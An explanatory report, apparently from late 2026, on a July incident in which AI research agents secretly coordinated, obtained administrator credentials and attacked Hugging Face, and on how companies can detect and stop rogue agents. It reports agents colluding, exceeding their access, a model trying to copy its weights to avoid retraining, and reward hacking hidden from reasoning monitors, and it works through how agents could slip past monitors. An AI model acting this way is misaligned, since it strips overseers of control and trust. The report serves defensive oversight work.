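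Cotra argues that the July agents had a motive to start more agents. They constantly sought general-purpose resources, but each had a fixed budget and an assigned task. New agents that no person had launched would have no assigned task taking up their time, and possibly no monitoring. The original agents could tell them to look for better ways to cheat. Cotra told Patel that if one of the July agents had found an easy way to start more agents, it would probably have posted it on the message board.

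A company also has a huge amount of compute, which Cotra thinks rogue agents could use if they got credentials like an ordinary employee's. She imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents running on a small fraction of it. Each time the company trained a better model, the agents could try to recruit it or tamper with its training data to make it loyal to them. Staff would be handing more of their work to AI, so a few unexplained jobs would be easy to miss.

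If 50 agents shared each copy of a trillion-parameter model, as assumed earlier, 100 agents would need about 32 processors and 10,000 would need about 3,200. Those are 0.03% and 3.2% of the processors in a data centre that has 100,000. A company that kept even rough records of processor use might notice the larger group, but it would need records of individual jobs to find the smaller one.

METR had already judged in the spring that agents could plausibly start a small rogue deployment. Cotra goes further and forecasts that the deployment would last. She is less certain about the later steps, which she calls plausible, and she says she lacks the expertise and visibility to judge fully how hard a lasting deployment would be. The difficulty depends on each company's security, and a dramatic improvement there could prove the forecast wrong. The forecast is also hard to check from outside, because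 the public would not hear about a covert deployment that worked.

### Copies with no central switch

Zhou and Freeman, the Anthropic researchers who experimented with television boxes, emphasise the different problem of weak, slow-spreading copies that nobody could switch off from one place. In the July attack, by contrast, every agent ran on OpenAI's hardware.

Patel finds external copies worrying too. He doubts that all the world's compute is more secure than Hugging Face's servers were, and he suspects that AI systems able to survive on unsecured machines will become more common because the others die out. He suggests that pausing AI development with such systems at large might be like trying to rid Florida of mosquitoes.

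Cotra agrees that within a couple of years open-weight models will probably do much of what alarms people about frontier models today. But she expects frontier models to be far more capable by then, and still best placed to gain power. She also thinks open-weight models have large benefits, including for safety research. Outside scientists can study them directly, whereas nobody outside OpenAI can run the research model behind most of the July attack.

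The two positions are compatible because they concern different dangers. Zhou and Freeman describe AI that would be very hard to remove but might not be very powerful. Cotra is concerned with AI that could become powerful before anyone noticed, even though one company could remove it if it knew about it.

### The sceptics' case

In Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026), Glyn Moody calls "rogue" an unhelpful anthropomorphism that makes for good headlines but obscures many important issues. He still counts three major incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents took over an old German-language wiki, used it as a message board and posed as its administrator. OpenAI apparently knew about this for months before the public did.

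Other sceptics blame the test environment more than the model. A commenter in the forum discussion *OpenAI model hacks into HuggingFace during cybersecurity* argued that OpenAI could have run the tests, at small to moderate cost, on machines whose only network connection was a narrow link to the model. The commenter wrote that current models can't "magically break out" by methods nobody can conceive of. On this view, the attack was evidence of a broken safety culture at OpenAI.

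Poor containment explains much of how the July agents got out, but not why hundreds of them joined an attack that nobody had asked for. Better containment is also a limited remedy, because a company can isolate a hacking test but can't cut a research agent off from the cluster where it is supposed to run experiments. Containment may also stay poor if, as Cotra argues, AI companies are developing models so fast that they are forced to cut corners.

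Cotra defends describing AI systems as having goals on practical grounds. She borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", which means treating a system as if it had goals when that helps predict its behaviour. People talk about what Microsoft wants in the same way, without thinking that a corporation has a mind. She accepts that the habit can mislead, because training shapes AI systems very differently from people. The choice of words has little effect on a defender's immediate task, since an unauthorised job needs stopping whether or not anybody calls it rogue.

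Security specialists such as Jeff Watkins, who commented on Palisade's break-in tests, consider criminals using AI agents the more immediate threat. They are probably right for most organisations, because criminals already have money, accounts and a reason to stay hidden. Their view is less persuasive for AI developers, whose own agents start with access that a criminal would have to steal.

Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* replies to people who played down the attack. It acknowledges that AI models had behaved worryingly before, but researchers caught those cases in controlled tests. 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI* adds that the attack did Hugging Face no major damage, but that a similar group of agents might have done far more harm to a less secure, more critical target.

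### The 2024 dispute over outside replication

Much of this disagreement goes back to an online debate in 2024. Segerie (2024), who worked at the French AI safety centre CeSIA, argued in *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* that the field was neglecting AI systems that could survive and spread on the open internet. In Segerie's view, if a graphics processor costs $1 an hour and an AI can reliably earn more than that, it can keep paying for copies of itself. The number of copies would probably level off, but the AI might persist like an endemic virus, because one surviving copy could start the spread again.

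Segerie also expected natural selection to favour copies that protected themselves, and estimated a 60% chance that a system able to adapt fully, hide and resist shutdown would set off a gradual, irreversible loss of control. Segerie proposed an international non-proliferation treaty and was very unsure about timing, suggesting anything from six months to five years.

The main critic in the comments thought the opposite. An AI at the fringes of society would have to fight off constant attempts to shut it down. To stay relevant, it would also have to improve as fast as the leading companies' models, with far less compute. A superintelligent AI might manage that, but with models around human level, the critic worried more about the millions that people would deliberately deploy, some of them on very sensitive work. The critic also thought people had mistaken replication for a danger in its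 own right, when it was mainly a concrete benchmark that happened to correlate with other dangers.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research took a middle position. He argued that if a model can't replicate and adapt, that mostly rules out the more direct dangers too, so the test is useful. He also thought escaped AI systems could matter if governments or companies tried to slow AI development down. He suggested that cutting off the escaped systems completely might be considerably harder than the slowdown itself, and that their presence could make a serious attempt to slow down 20% less likely to work.

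They also disagreed about compute. The critic thought that crime would be hard to stop, but that it would be relatively easy to stop agents from paying for compute, and that a larger population of them would be easier to detect. Greenblatt doubted that legitimate compute would be so easy to restrict. But he too worried about internal access, writing that even an AI unable to survive outside might cause serious problems if its developer gave it a great deal of access with few controls. In 2026 Cotra argued from much the same concern, citing the July attack as evidence.

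METR examined the outside scenario later in 2024 and then stopped prioritising a specific threshold for it. That decision was about where to put effort and does not contradict the earlier finding that there was no decisive barrier.

### What developers' safety frameworks say now

The leading developers have also moved away from replication as a trigger for action. Air and colleagues' account of Anthropic's changes largely matches the company's own documents. According to the revision history in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026, version effective July), the company replaced its threshold for autonomous replication and adaptation in October 2024 with a "checkpoint" for autonomous abilities. Reaching the checkpoint meant more testing and faster preparation but did not automatically trigger stronger safeguards. Anthropic had decided that replication abilities, at the levels it first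 considered, did not require them.

The checkpoint in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. The policy mentioned replication only as an example of a related ability that might need attention. The agents METR studied a year later were well past that checkpoint, at least on work whose results were easy to check.

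The July 2026 policy has no replication threshold. Two of its four thresholds concern chemical and biological weapons, and a third concerns AI that automates research. The fourth covers AI systems that people rely on heavily, that have extensive access to sensitive assets, and that could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe substantially more likely. Anthropic expects this threshold to apply first inside major AI companies. In a situation close to Cotra's scenario, a model there could influence how its successors are trained and distort the evidence about their safety.

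OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) still lists autonomous replication and adaptation, but as a research category, not a tracked one, because OpenAI considered the threat model for replication too immature. OpenAI defines it as the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown, acquire resources and commit crimes that together cause severe harm, without relying on abilities the company already tracks. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. To be tracked, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

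Hacking is a tracked category, and at its highest level OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Nolan (2026) reports in the business magazine Fortune that, according to experts, the July models may have crossed into a category that should have restricted OpenAI's work. A replication threshold was therefore not the only rule that might have applied. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* separately defines loss of control to include being unable to reliably shut down a model, whether or not it has copied itself.

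Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) does not list replication among its risk domains either. It does have a tracked level for stealth and situational awareness, roughly how well a model can hide what it is doing and understand its circumstances. These abilities would help an AI stay hidden anywhere, but Google groups them with misalignment and AI research.

These frameworks fit the view that internal access is the more urgent problem. They cover only a company's own frontier models, so they would do little about the small replicators that Zhou and Freeman describe, which could use an open-weight model from any developer.

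### Would a weak model matter after escaping?

People who give outside replication a low priority generally expect stronger models to keep weaker ones in check. Open-weight models are roughly three to seven months behind the best closed ones, and an escaped model would also be short of compute. If agents took in 5% of the money reported lost to business email fraud, they could rent about 7,000 processors, or 7% of the number in a single 100,000-processor data centre. Patel expects OpenAI and Anthropic to hold most of the world's compute from 2028, which would leave an outside AI even further behind.

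But a stronger model protects only those who can use it. Hugging Face could not use commercial models to analyse the July attack because of the models' safety filters. Most owners of infected television boxes have no one looking after their devices. The BadBox 2.0 botnet survived a joint effort against it by several companies, though it had no intelligence.

A weak escaped model could therefore last a long time in neglected places and do the kind of damage ordinary criminals do, without competing with the leading companies. It would matter more if those companies slowed down, as Greenblatt argued, because it might then have time to catch up. The most direct evidence would come from testing a replicating open-weight model against defenders equipped with a frontier model, but nobody has published such a test.

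### Do better models favour hiding or finding?

The agents of early 2026 were poor at hiding, and the July agents were hardly better. When the July agents gained administrator access to an OpenAI cluster on 19 July, their activity set off the alarm that ended the tests. Cotra doubts that this reflects a lasting weakness. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and barely thought about people. She thinks that if they had read that human reviewers would check their work, they would probably have put similar effort into deceiving the reviewers. The same models can write sensitively about a user's family, so they evidently know a lot about how people think.

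This is a conjecture, and it can't be tested on the main model for now because OpenAI has shut that model down. But small improvements in stealth could have a large effect. In the earlier example, an agent that needed 250 actions had a 0.6% chance of getting past a monitor that caught 2% of them. If a better agent needed only 125 actions and the monitor caught 1% of them, its chance would rise to 28%. The monitor would have to catch 4% of those actions, instead of 1%, to bring the chance back down to 0.6%.

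Better models also help the people searching for rogue agents. Hugging Face's AI-assisted alert system caught the July attack over a weekend. MINT Research's *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026) notes OpenAI's finding that automated monitors reading the agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. Such monitors are one of the best tools for finding these agents, but OpenAI was not running them during the tests, so the attack is weak evidence that models have become too good at hiding.

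Investigators' growing reliance on AI could have the opposite effect. Cotra, whose team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, fears that people would blame a misleading summary on carelessness, because AI agents are often careless.

### Does internal access make escape unnecessary?

An agent inside an AI company has better hardware than it could easily get elsewhere, and the company pays for it. If its goal is only to finish a task or influence the next model, it may have no reason to copy its weights elsewhere. The July agents fit this pattern, as far as anyone has reported.

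An earlier test of Claude Opus 4 supports the opposite view. Platformer reported that the model tried to steal and back up its own weights when researchers led it to believe that a hostile organisation would retrain it. The situation was artificial, but it illustrates why an AI might want more than internal compute. If it expects its developer to change it or switch it off, it has a reason to want a copy that the developer can't reach.

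Cotra thinks agents inside a company might also set up deployments outside it, using their own weights if they could take them and open-weight models if they couldn't. An agent that stayed inside would have access to more compute, but it would be running on the systems of a single company, which could stop every job it couldn't account for.

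## Where should monitoring look first?

A company can't watch everything its agents do with equal care, so it has to decide which signs justify an immediate alert, even at night. A sign is more useful if it appears while the AI is still easy to stop, if it is rare in normal work, and if the person alerted can act on it at once.

The tests for timing and action are connected. Suppose L is the time between the first visible sign and serious harm, D is the delay before somebody notices the sign, and R is the time people then take to stop the activity. The margin for error is

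margin = L − (D + R).

Before the attack on Hugging Face, L was about 60 days, measured from the agents' first message to the first extraction of internal data. An OpenAI team noticed the messages after about two weeks, which left the company about 46 days to act, but R was longer than that.

Google DeepMind (2026) tracks three similar quantities for its own monitors: coverage (the share of activity they monitor), recall (the share of misbehaviour they catch) and time to response. Coverage and recall multiply, so if monitors cover 90% of activity and catch 80% of the misbehaviour in it, they catch 72% of misbehaviour overall.

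The table applies the three tests to five signs. The answers are judgments based on the incidents and experiments so far.

| Sign | Is it early? | Is it rare in normal work? | Who can act at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing transfer of weights | Late, but before a stolen copy can run | Yes, at the edge of the developer's network | The developer, by blocking the transfer |
| New or unusual credentials | Usually | Yes for administrator accounts, no for ordinary logins | Whoever issued the credential |
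| Unexplained compute use | As soon as the job starts | Only if every job has a named owner | The cluster's administrator or the cloud provider |
| Unexpected communication between agents | Very early in the 2026 case | Yes, if the agents are supposed to work alone | The team running the agents |
| Payments or new accounts | Early for rented machines, often absent inside a developer | Yes, unless the agent's job involves buying things | The bank, card issuer or service provider |

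Inside an AI company, new administrator credentials and jobs without an owner deserve attention first. Both can appear before an agent has done much damage, and the company has the authority to cancel them. Outside the company, the best place to look is usually hardware rental providers.

### Outgoing transfers of weights

A developer can make weights harder to steal by limiting how much data leaves the systems that hold them. Anthropic announced such limits in May 2025, when it introduced stricter security for Claude Opus 4.

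If a developer let only 10 GB a day leave the system that stores a trillion-parameter model, sending out the model's 1,000 GB of weights would take 100 days. It would take 2.2 hours over an unrestricted one-gigabit-a-second connection. Mandiant's median time for detecting an intruder in 2025 was 14 days, by which point a thief would have only 14% of the file and no working model.

The limit does not reveal a theft in progress, so developers combine it with detection. Since the July attack, OpenAI has restricted outgoing connections from its research clusters to a short list of approved destinations. It also checks approved connections for unusual volume and signs of intrusion or data theft. Separate firewalls enforce the restrictions, and OpenAI is adding controls to stop agents, or any service they have taken over, from changing them.

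*Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the research organisation RAND, recommends related precautions, including keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. Having fewer copies also reduces the number of routes out that a developer has to monitor.

A cap on outgoing data can interfere with legitimate work. If a token is about four bytes, a 10 GB cap allows around 2.5 billion tokens of text, which is plenty for a research team reading its results. But a popular chatbot could easily exceed that, and researchers sometimes need to send large datasets to another site. A developer can set different limits for different systems and require a second person to approve exceptions.

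An attempt to move the weights is a late warning sign, because the agent or intruder has already got close to them. It is still worth blocking automatically, because it is the developer's last chance to deal with the problem alone. Once a copy is running elsewhere, the developer needs help from other companies and perhaps courts.

### New or unusual credentials

Agents log in to services all day, so an ordinary login is a poor warning sign. The creation of an administrator account is much rarer, as is an agent's first use of another team's credential. Either event can trigger an alert that someone checks against a list of approved changes.

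Narrow permissions and a short lifetime limit the harm when a credential ends up in the wrong hands. Fast revocation also helps, because the issuer can cancel the credential before it expires.

A credential stolen at a random point in its lifetime remains valid, on average, for half that lifetime. A thief would get about six months from a token that lasts a year, but only 30 minutes from one that lasts an hour. The shorter lifetime limits the thief's access even if nobody notices the theft.

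Giving each agent its own credential also helps with the response, because an administrator can cancel one agent's access without interrupting thousands of others. In early July, between the first clean-up and the attack, OpenAI stopped giving new research jobs the credential its agents had shared.

Companies can also plant decoy passwords and files, as security teams have long done. No legitimate program needs these decoys, so almost any use of one deserves investigation. OpenAI is adding tripwires based on deception to its research systems but has not published details.

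Monitoring can also check a sensitive action before it happens. OpenAI's coding product has an "auto-review" mode, in which a second model examines any action that needs elevated permission, then blocks it or asks the user to confirm it. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each agent run it tested from the Hugging Face incident. Blocking an action this way reduces R to almost nothing, but the agent has to wait for each review.

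These precautions add work. Programs fail when a short-lived credential doesn't renew in time, and researchers with narrow permissions have to ask for access more often. The inconvenience is easiest to justify for credentials that can create accounts, start jobs or open a central store of secrets.

### Unexplained compute and cloud identity checks

On a company's own cluster, the simplest measure is to refuse any job that doesn't name a responsible person and a purpose. This check happens before the agent has used any compute. If staff often forget to register their work, unexplained jobs will be so common that nobody investigates them, which makes good records more important than a sophisticated monitor.

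OpenAI is building tools that let responders find and halt evaluation jobs across the company by type of job, agent or task. In an emergency, they would not have to track down each job separately.

A cloud provider has no list of the jobs its customers approved, but it can check who a customer is, watch for sudden changes in use and contact the account's owner. Identity checks may prevent an AI from opening an account, and they give the provider a person or company to call when something looks wrong.

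The United States has considered making such checks compulsory. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to develop rules for identifying foreign customers of American cloud providers, and the department published a proposal three years later. It would have required providers and their foreign resellers to verify each customer's identity and collect details such as name, address, source of payment and contact information. A separate part of the proposal, based on a 2023 order by President Biden, would have required reports about foreign customers training large AI models that could be used for malicious hacking.

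Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, which removed the main basis for the reports on AI training. The 2021 order remained, but the department had not issued a final rule on identity checks by late 2025. Many providers check payment details or ask for identification for their own reasons, such as preventing fraud. China's Cybersecurity Law already requires companies to verify users' identities for many internet services.

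Even the American proposal mainly targeted foreign hackers. A rule aimed at autonomous AI would also need to cover domestic customers, since an AI can run in any country. A very large number of students, researchers and small businesses would then have to prove their identity. A government could reduce this burden by requiring the full check only for customers who rent enough hardware to run a large model.

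### Unexpected communication between agents

Messages between agents were the earliest sign of trouble in 2026, but communication isn't suspicious in itself. OpenAI, for example, trains its models to divide work through an official collaboration tool. An approved channel makes monitoring easier because messages sent any other way stand out. If a task requires agents to work alone, any message between them is worth checking.

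OpenAI's later review of one training run shows why monitoring should track severity as well as frequency. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, but the rate of more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't supposed to, rose sharply.

OpenAI is now writing triggers that define which behaviour staff must escalate and how urgently. They include attempts to get around a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and interference with another company's security. Under such a rule, the first message board would have counted as an incident whatever the agents were discussing.

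The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, advises companies to monitor sequences of behaviour, because individual actions such as installing a package, looking up a credential or sending a request can still look harmless. Hugging Face said that investigating the attack it suffered meant connecting "thousands of low-signal events across several systems", as quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*. A sequence is rarer than any of its parts, so alerts based on sequences produce fewer false alarms, but they come later.

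### Payments and new accounts

An agent that writes code seldom needs to buy anything or open an account with a cloud provider or a bank, so an attempt to do either is a strong sign that it has left its task. The company can require approval for both, which lets somebody refuse before the action goes through.

An agent that runs a shop makes payments routinely, so only unusual payments, such as a first payment to a company that rents out processors, are useful warning signs. Banks already look for unusual transactions, but they see only the payment and the customer's history. The agent's owner knows what the agent is supposed to buy, so spending limits work best when the owner sets them.

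Payments are most useful as a sign when agents rent their hardware, because the first payment may come before the first copy starts running.

### Reading the model's reasoning

All five signs come from what an agent does. Chain-of-thought monitoring, in which another program reads the model's written reasoning, can sometimes reveal a plan before the agent carries it out, so it may provide the earliest sign.

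OpenAI had used such monitors for some time, mostly on its staff's use of coding agents, but not on the evaluations that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI estimates that its current system would have given more than a day's warning of the breach. The actual alert came eight days after the breach began.

This is encouraging, but the test used an incident that OpenAI had already studied closely. OpenAI has not said how many false alarms the same system would have raised over those weeks. People would also have had to respond well, which they failed to do in June.

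The monitors now cover reinforcement learning and evaluations for frontier models, and OpenAI aims to extend them to every job in which a model has access to tools. The monitors examine models' actions as well as their reasoning. The goal is to notify staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity. If staff can't rule out a serious alert within another 30 minutes, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

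If that rule had been in force on 19 July, responders would have had to clear the alert or pause the tests by about 12:33. The agents read OpenAI's stored secrets at about 14:43 and created their administrator account at 16:48, so pausing the tests on time would have prevented both.

#### Google's penalty finding

A model's reasoning is useful as evidence only while the model keeps writing down what it is doing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) described what happened when training penalised a model for what it wrote in its reasoning. The model was learning to reward hack, which means taking shortcuts that earn a good score without doing the task properly.

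According to figures quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), language associated with these shortcuts became 61% less frequent during training, but features of the answers that indicated shortcuts became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of the original 100 but only 80 of the 126, so the number it didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Anyone who judged progress by the reasoning alone would have seen an improvement even though the model was cheating more.

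In a comparable run where the penalty could not affect the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change. But the experiment was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. The penalized model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so a monitor reading its reasoning would have remained useful.

OpenAI had warned of this problem the year before in *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), which found that penalising "bad thoughts" didn't stop most misbehaviour and led models to hide their intent. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was aware of the risk and said the company had designed its training to minimise it. Since the incident, OpenAI has also planned to discourage misaligned behaviour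 more widely during training. Google's result is a good reason to base such penalties on a model's actions rather than its reasoning.

#### Will oversight get harder?

*Loss of Oversight*, a May 2026 UK AI Security Institute paper by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, examines how long current methods are likely to work. It draws on a literature review and interviews with 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, and concludes that these methods depend on properties of AI systems that will probably erode unless developers act to preserve them.

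The institute's summary, *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, says that existing techniques largely work well on today's systems but identifies more than twenty ways they could degrade. For example, future models might reason in internal states that people can't read. The experts disagreed about how likely this is and whether monitoring actions would then be enough to prevent harm. Taylor (2026), summarising *Loss of Oversight*, describes written reasoning as the most informative signal at present, and monitoring actions alone as a minimum that works best when a harmful action is obviously incriminating.

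The institute has since tested frontier models for the properties its report discussed. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2 December 2026) reported that many of these properties were weakening, some faster than the institute had expected. Google DeepMind's *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* (2026) says that if reasoning stops being a reliable guide, the company will probably rely next on AI control, which means safeguards meant to work even if the model is trying to defeat them.

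This strengthens the case for watching resources. An agent may stop writing down its plans, but it still needs processors and permission to use them, and the systems that supply these keep their own records. Reasoning monitors should get a lot of attention while they work well, as long as companies also maintain their records of jobs and credentials.

### Who may stop a run

The most important part of OpenAI's new procedure may be what it requires when staff are unsure. In June, the on-call staff needed a reason to stop the evaluation and decided they didn't have one. Under the new procedure, they must stop an evaluation unless they have a reason to let it continue, so someone who gets an ambiguous alert no longer has to justify an expensive interruption to senior researchers.

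Staff who receive the most severe alerts can end the experiments themselves. OpenAI is also working on a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds quickly. It is clarifying who decides to isolate a system, notify other companies and allow work to resume. Deciding to resume needs as much care as deciding to stop, since OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July without understanding what had gone wrong.

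A company can test these arrangements with a drill. It could start a harmless unauthorised job without warning the responders, then record when they notice it, when somebody decides to stop it and when the last process ends. These times would show whether detection, the decision or the shutdown is slow, and each problem requires a different remedy.

### Sharing warnings and investigating incidents

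An alert at one company may explain an intrusion at another. After the July attack, Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. OpenAI published its technical report about a month later. The report helps other companies prepare, but a company under attack needs a phone number and a short list of affected credentials the same day.

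Governments have begun to create channels for reporting AI threats and incidents. The US AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed a centre for sharing information about AI security threats and called for federal plans for cyber incidents to take AI into account. California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury.

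Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the EU's AI Act probably doesn't require a report on the July attack, because it exempts testing before a product reaches the market and ties its reporting duty to market access. OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. If Küsters is right, a reporting duty based on whether a model is for sale is a poor fit for incidents that start in a laboratory.

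Reporting only serious harm also leaves out a lot of evidence. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) uses aviation and healthcare as models, where formal systems collect reports of near-misses as well as accidents. The messages that OpenAI staff saw in May would have made a useful near-miss report, because nobody outside the company had yet suffered a major intrusion.

METR wants companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Independent researchers would lead the investigations or review them closely. METR's Frontier Risk Report had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions.

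Investigators would first establish what happened, including which safeguards were active and whether the agent tried to deceive people. To find the cause, they might then search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour, or retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests publishing a narrower account sooner.

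The August investigation of the July attack met only some of these conditions. Wijk and colleagues had transcripts and staff to question, and they used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. OpenAI first planned a two-day visit, then invited the team back twice after they raised questions and pointed out limits in the data. But the training incidents and OpenAI's planned remedies were outside their scope, so they could explain what the agents did much better than how training had produced that behavior.

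The UK AI Security Institute faced the same problem after its own agents targeted real people in July. It disclosed the incident, and *Updates on AISI's work* records that it published an investigation in October into why the model had behaved that way. Anthropic, which built the model, published a separate assessment. Two accounts are more reliable than one because the organisations had different reasons to be embarrassed, though both had a stake in the findings.

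### If one company can't stop it

Emergency plans have to cover an AI that is already running on machines its developer doesn't control. RAND Europe's 2025 report *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* divides the work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. It recommends that governments and companies agree beforehand on definitions, reporting channels and responsibilities. A cloud provider should know before an emergency how to check that a caller from a rival company is genuine, and whether it may legally close a customer's account.

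Another RAND paper from 2025, Michael Vermeer's *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, considers the extreme case of an AI that has spread around the world. It examines disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, shutting down the internet and releasing specialised AI to hunt the rogue AI. All three would be very hard to carry out, might fail and could do enormous damage. Hospitals, banks and the people coordinating the response depend on the same electronics and networks.

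Because these last resorts are poor, early, local action is much more valuable. Pausing an evaluation for an afternoon is a minor nuisance by comparison, even if the alert is false.

### What monitoring costs

False alarms are the largest recurring cost. Küsters points out that detecting misbehaviour in one agent's record is different from running a useful alarm across millions of them. Suppose a company runs a million agent sessions a day, ten of which are dangerous. A monitor that catches 90% of the dangerous sessions and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others would raise nine correct alerts and about 1,000 false ones. If each alert takes half an hour to check, the company needs about 63 people working eight-hour shifts every day to check them all.

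Requiring a second, independent sign would greatly reduce false alerts. If that sign appears in 80% of the dangerous sessions and 1% of the harmless ones, the company would get about seven correct alerts and ten false ones, but would miss two more dangerous sessions. A sensible compromise is to pause the session immediately for the rarest and most serious signs, such as an unapproved administrator account, and to wait for a second sign before alerting anyone about the rest.

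Monitoring also uses compute. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that a newer OpenAI system, which checks the model's internal activity at every token, adds roughly 20% to the compute bill. OpenAI has made the system mandatory for its most capable training runs, so it evidently considers the extra compute acceptable there. A smaller company might prefer to spend the money on better job records, which cost far less.

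The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Agents handle private messages, medical questions and details of unreleased products, and a monitor that reads everything an agent reads will see them too. Identity checks create collections of documents that thieves would want. Companies can limit the exposure by having software read the material first, showing people only the parts it flags and deleting the rest after a fixed period. Deleting records too soon would make a long-running intrusion impossible to reconstruct, so investigators will want to keep them longer than privacy officers will.

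Finally, pauses slow research down. OpenAI stopped training for two weeks after the July attack, according to Fortune, a serious loss for a company in a close race. Researchers under that pressure may resent a monitor that interrupts them with false alarms, and managers may be tempted to raise the threshold for an alert. But if each serious alert paused work for an hour or two, it would take well over a hundred of them to add up to two weeks.
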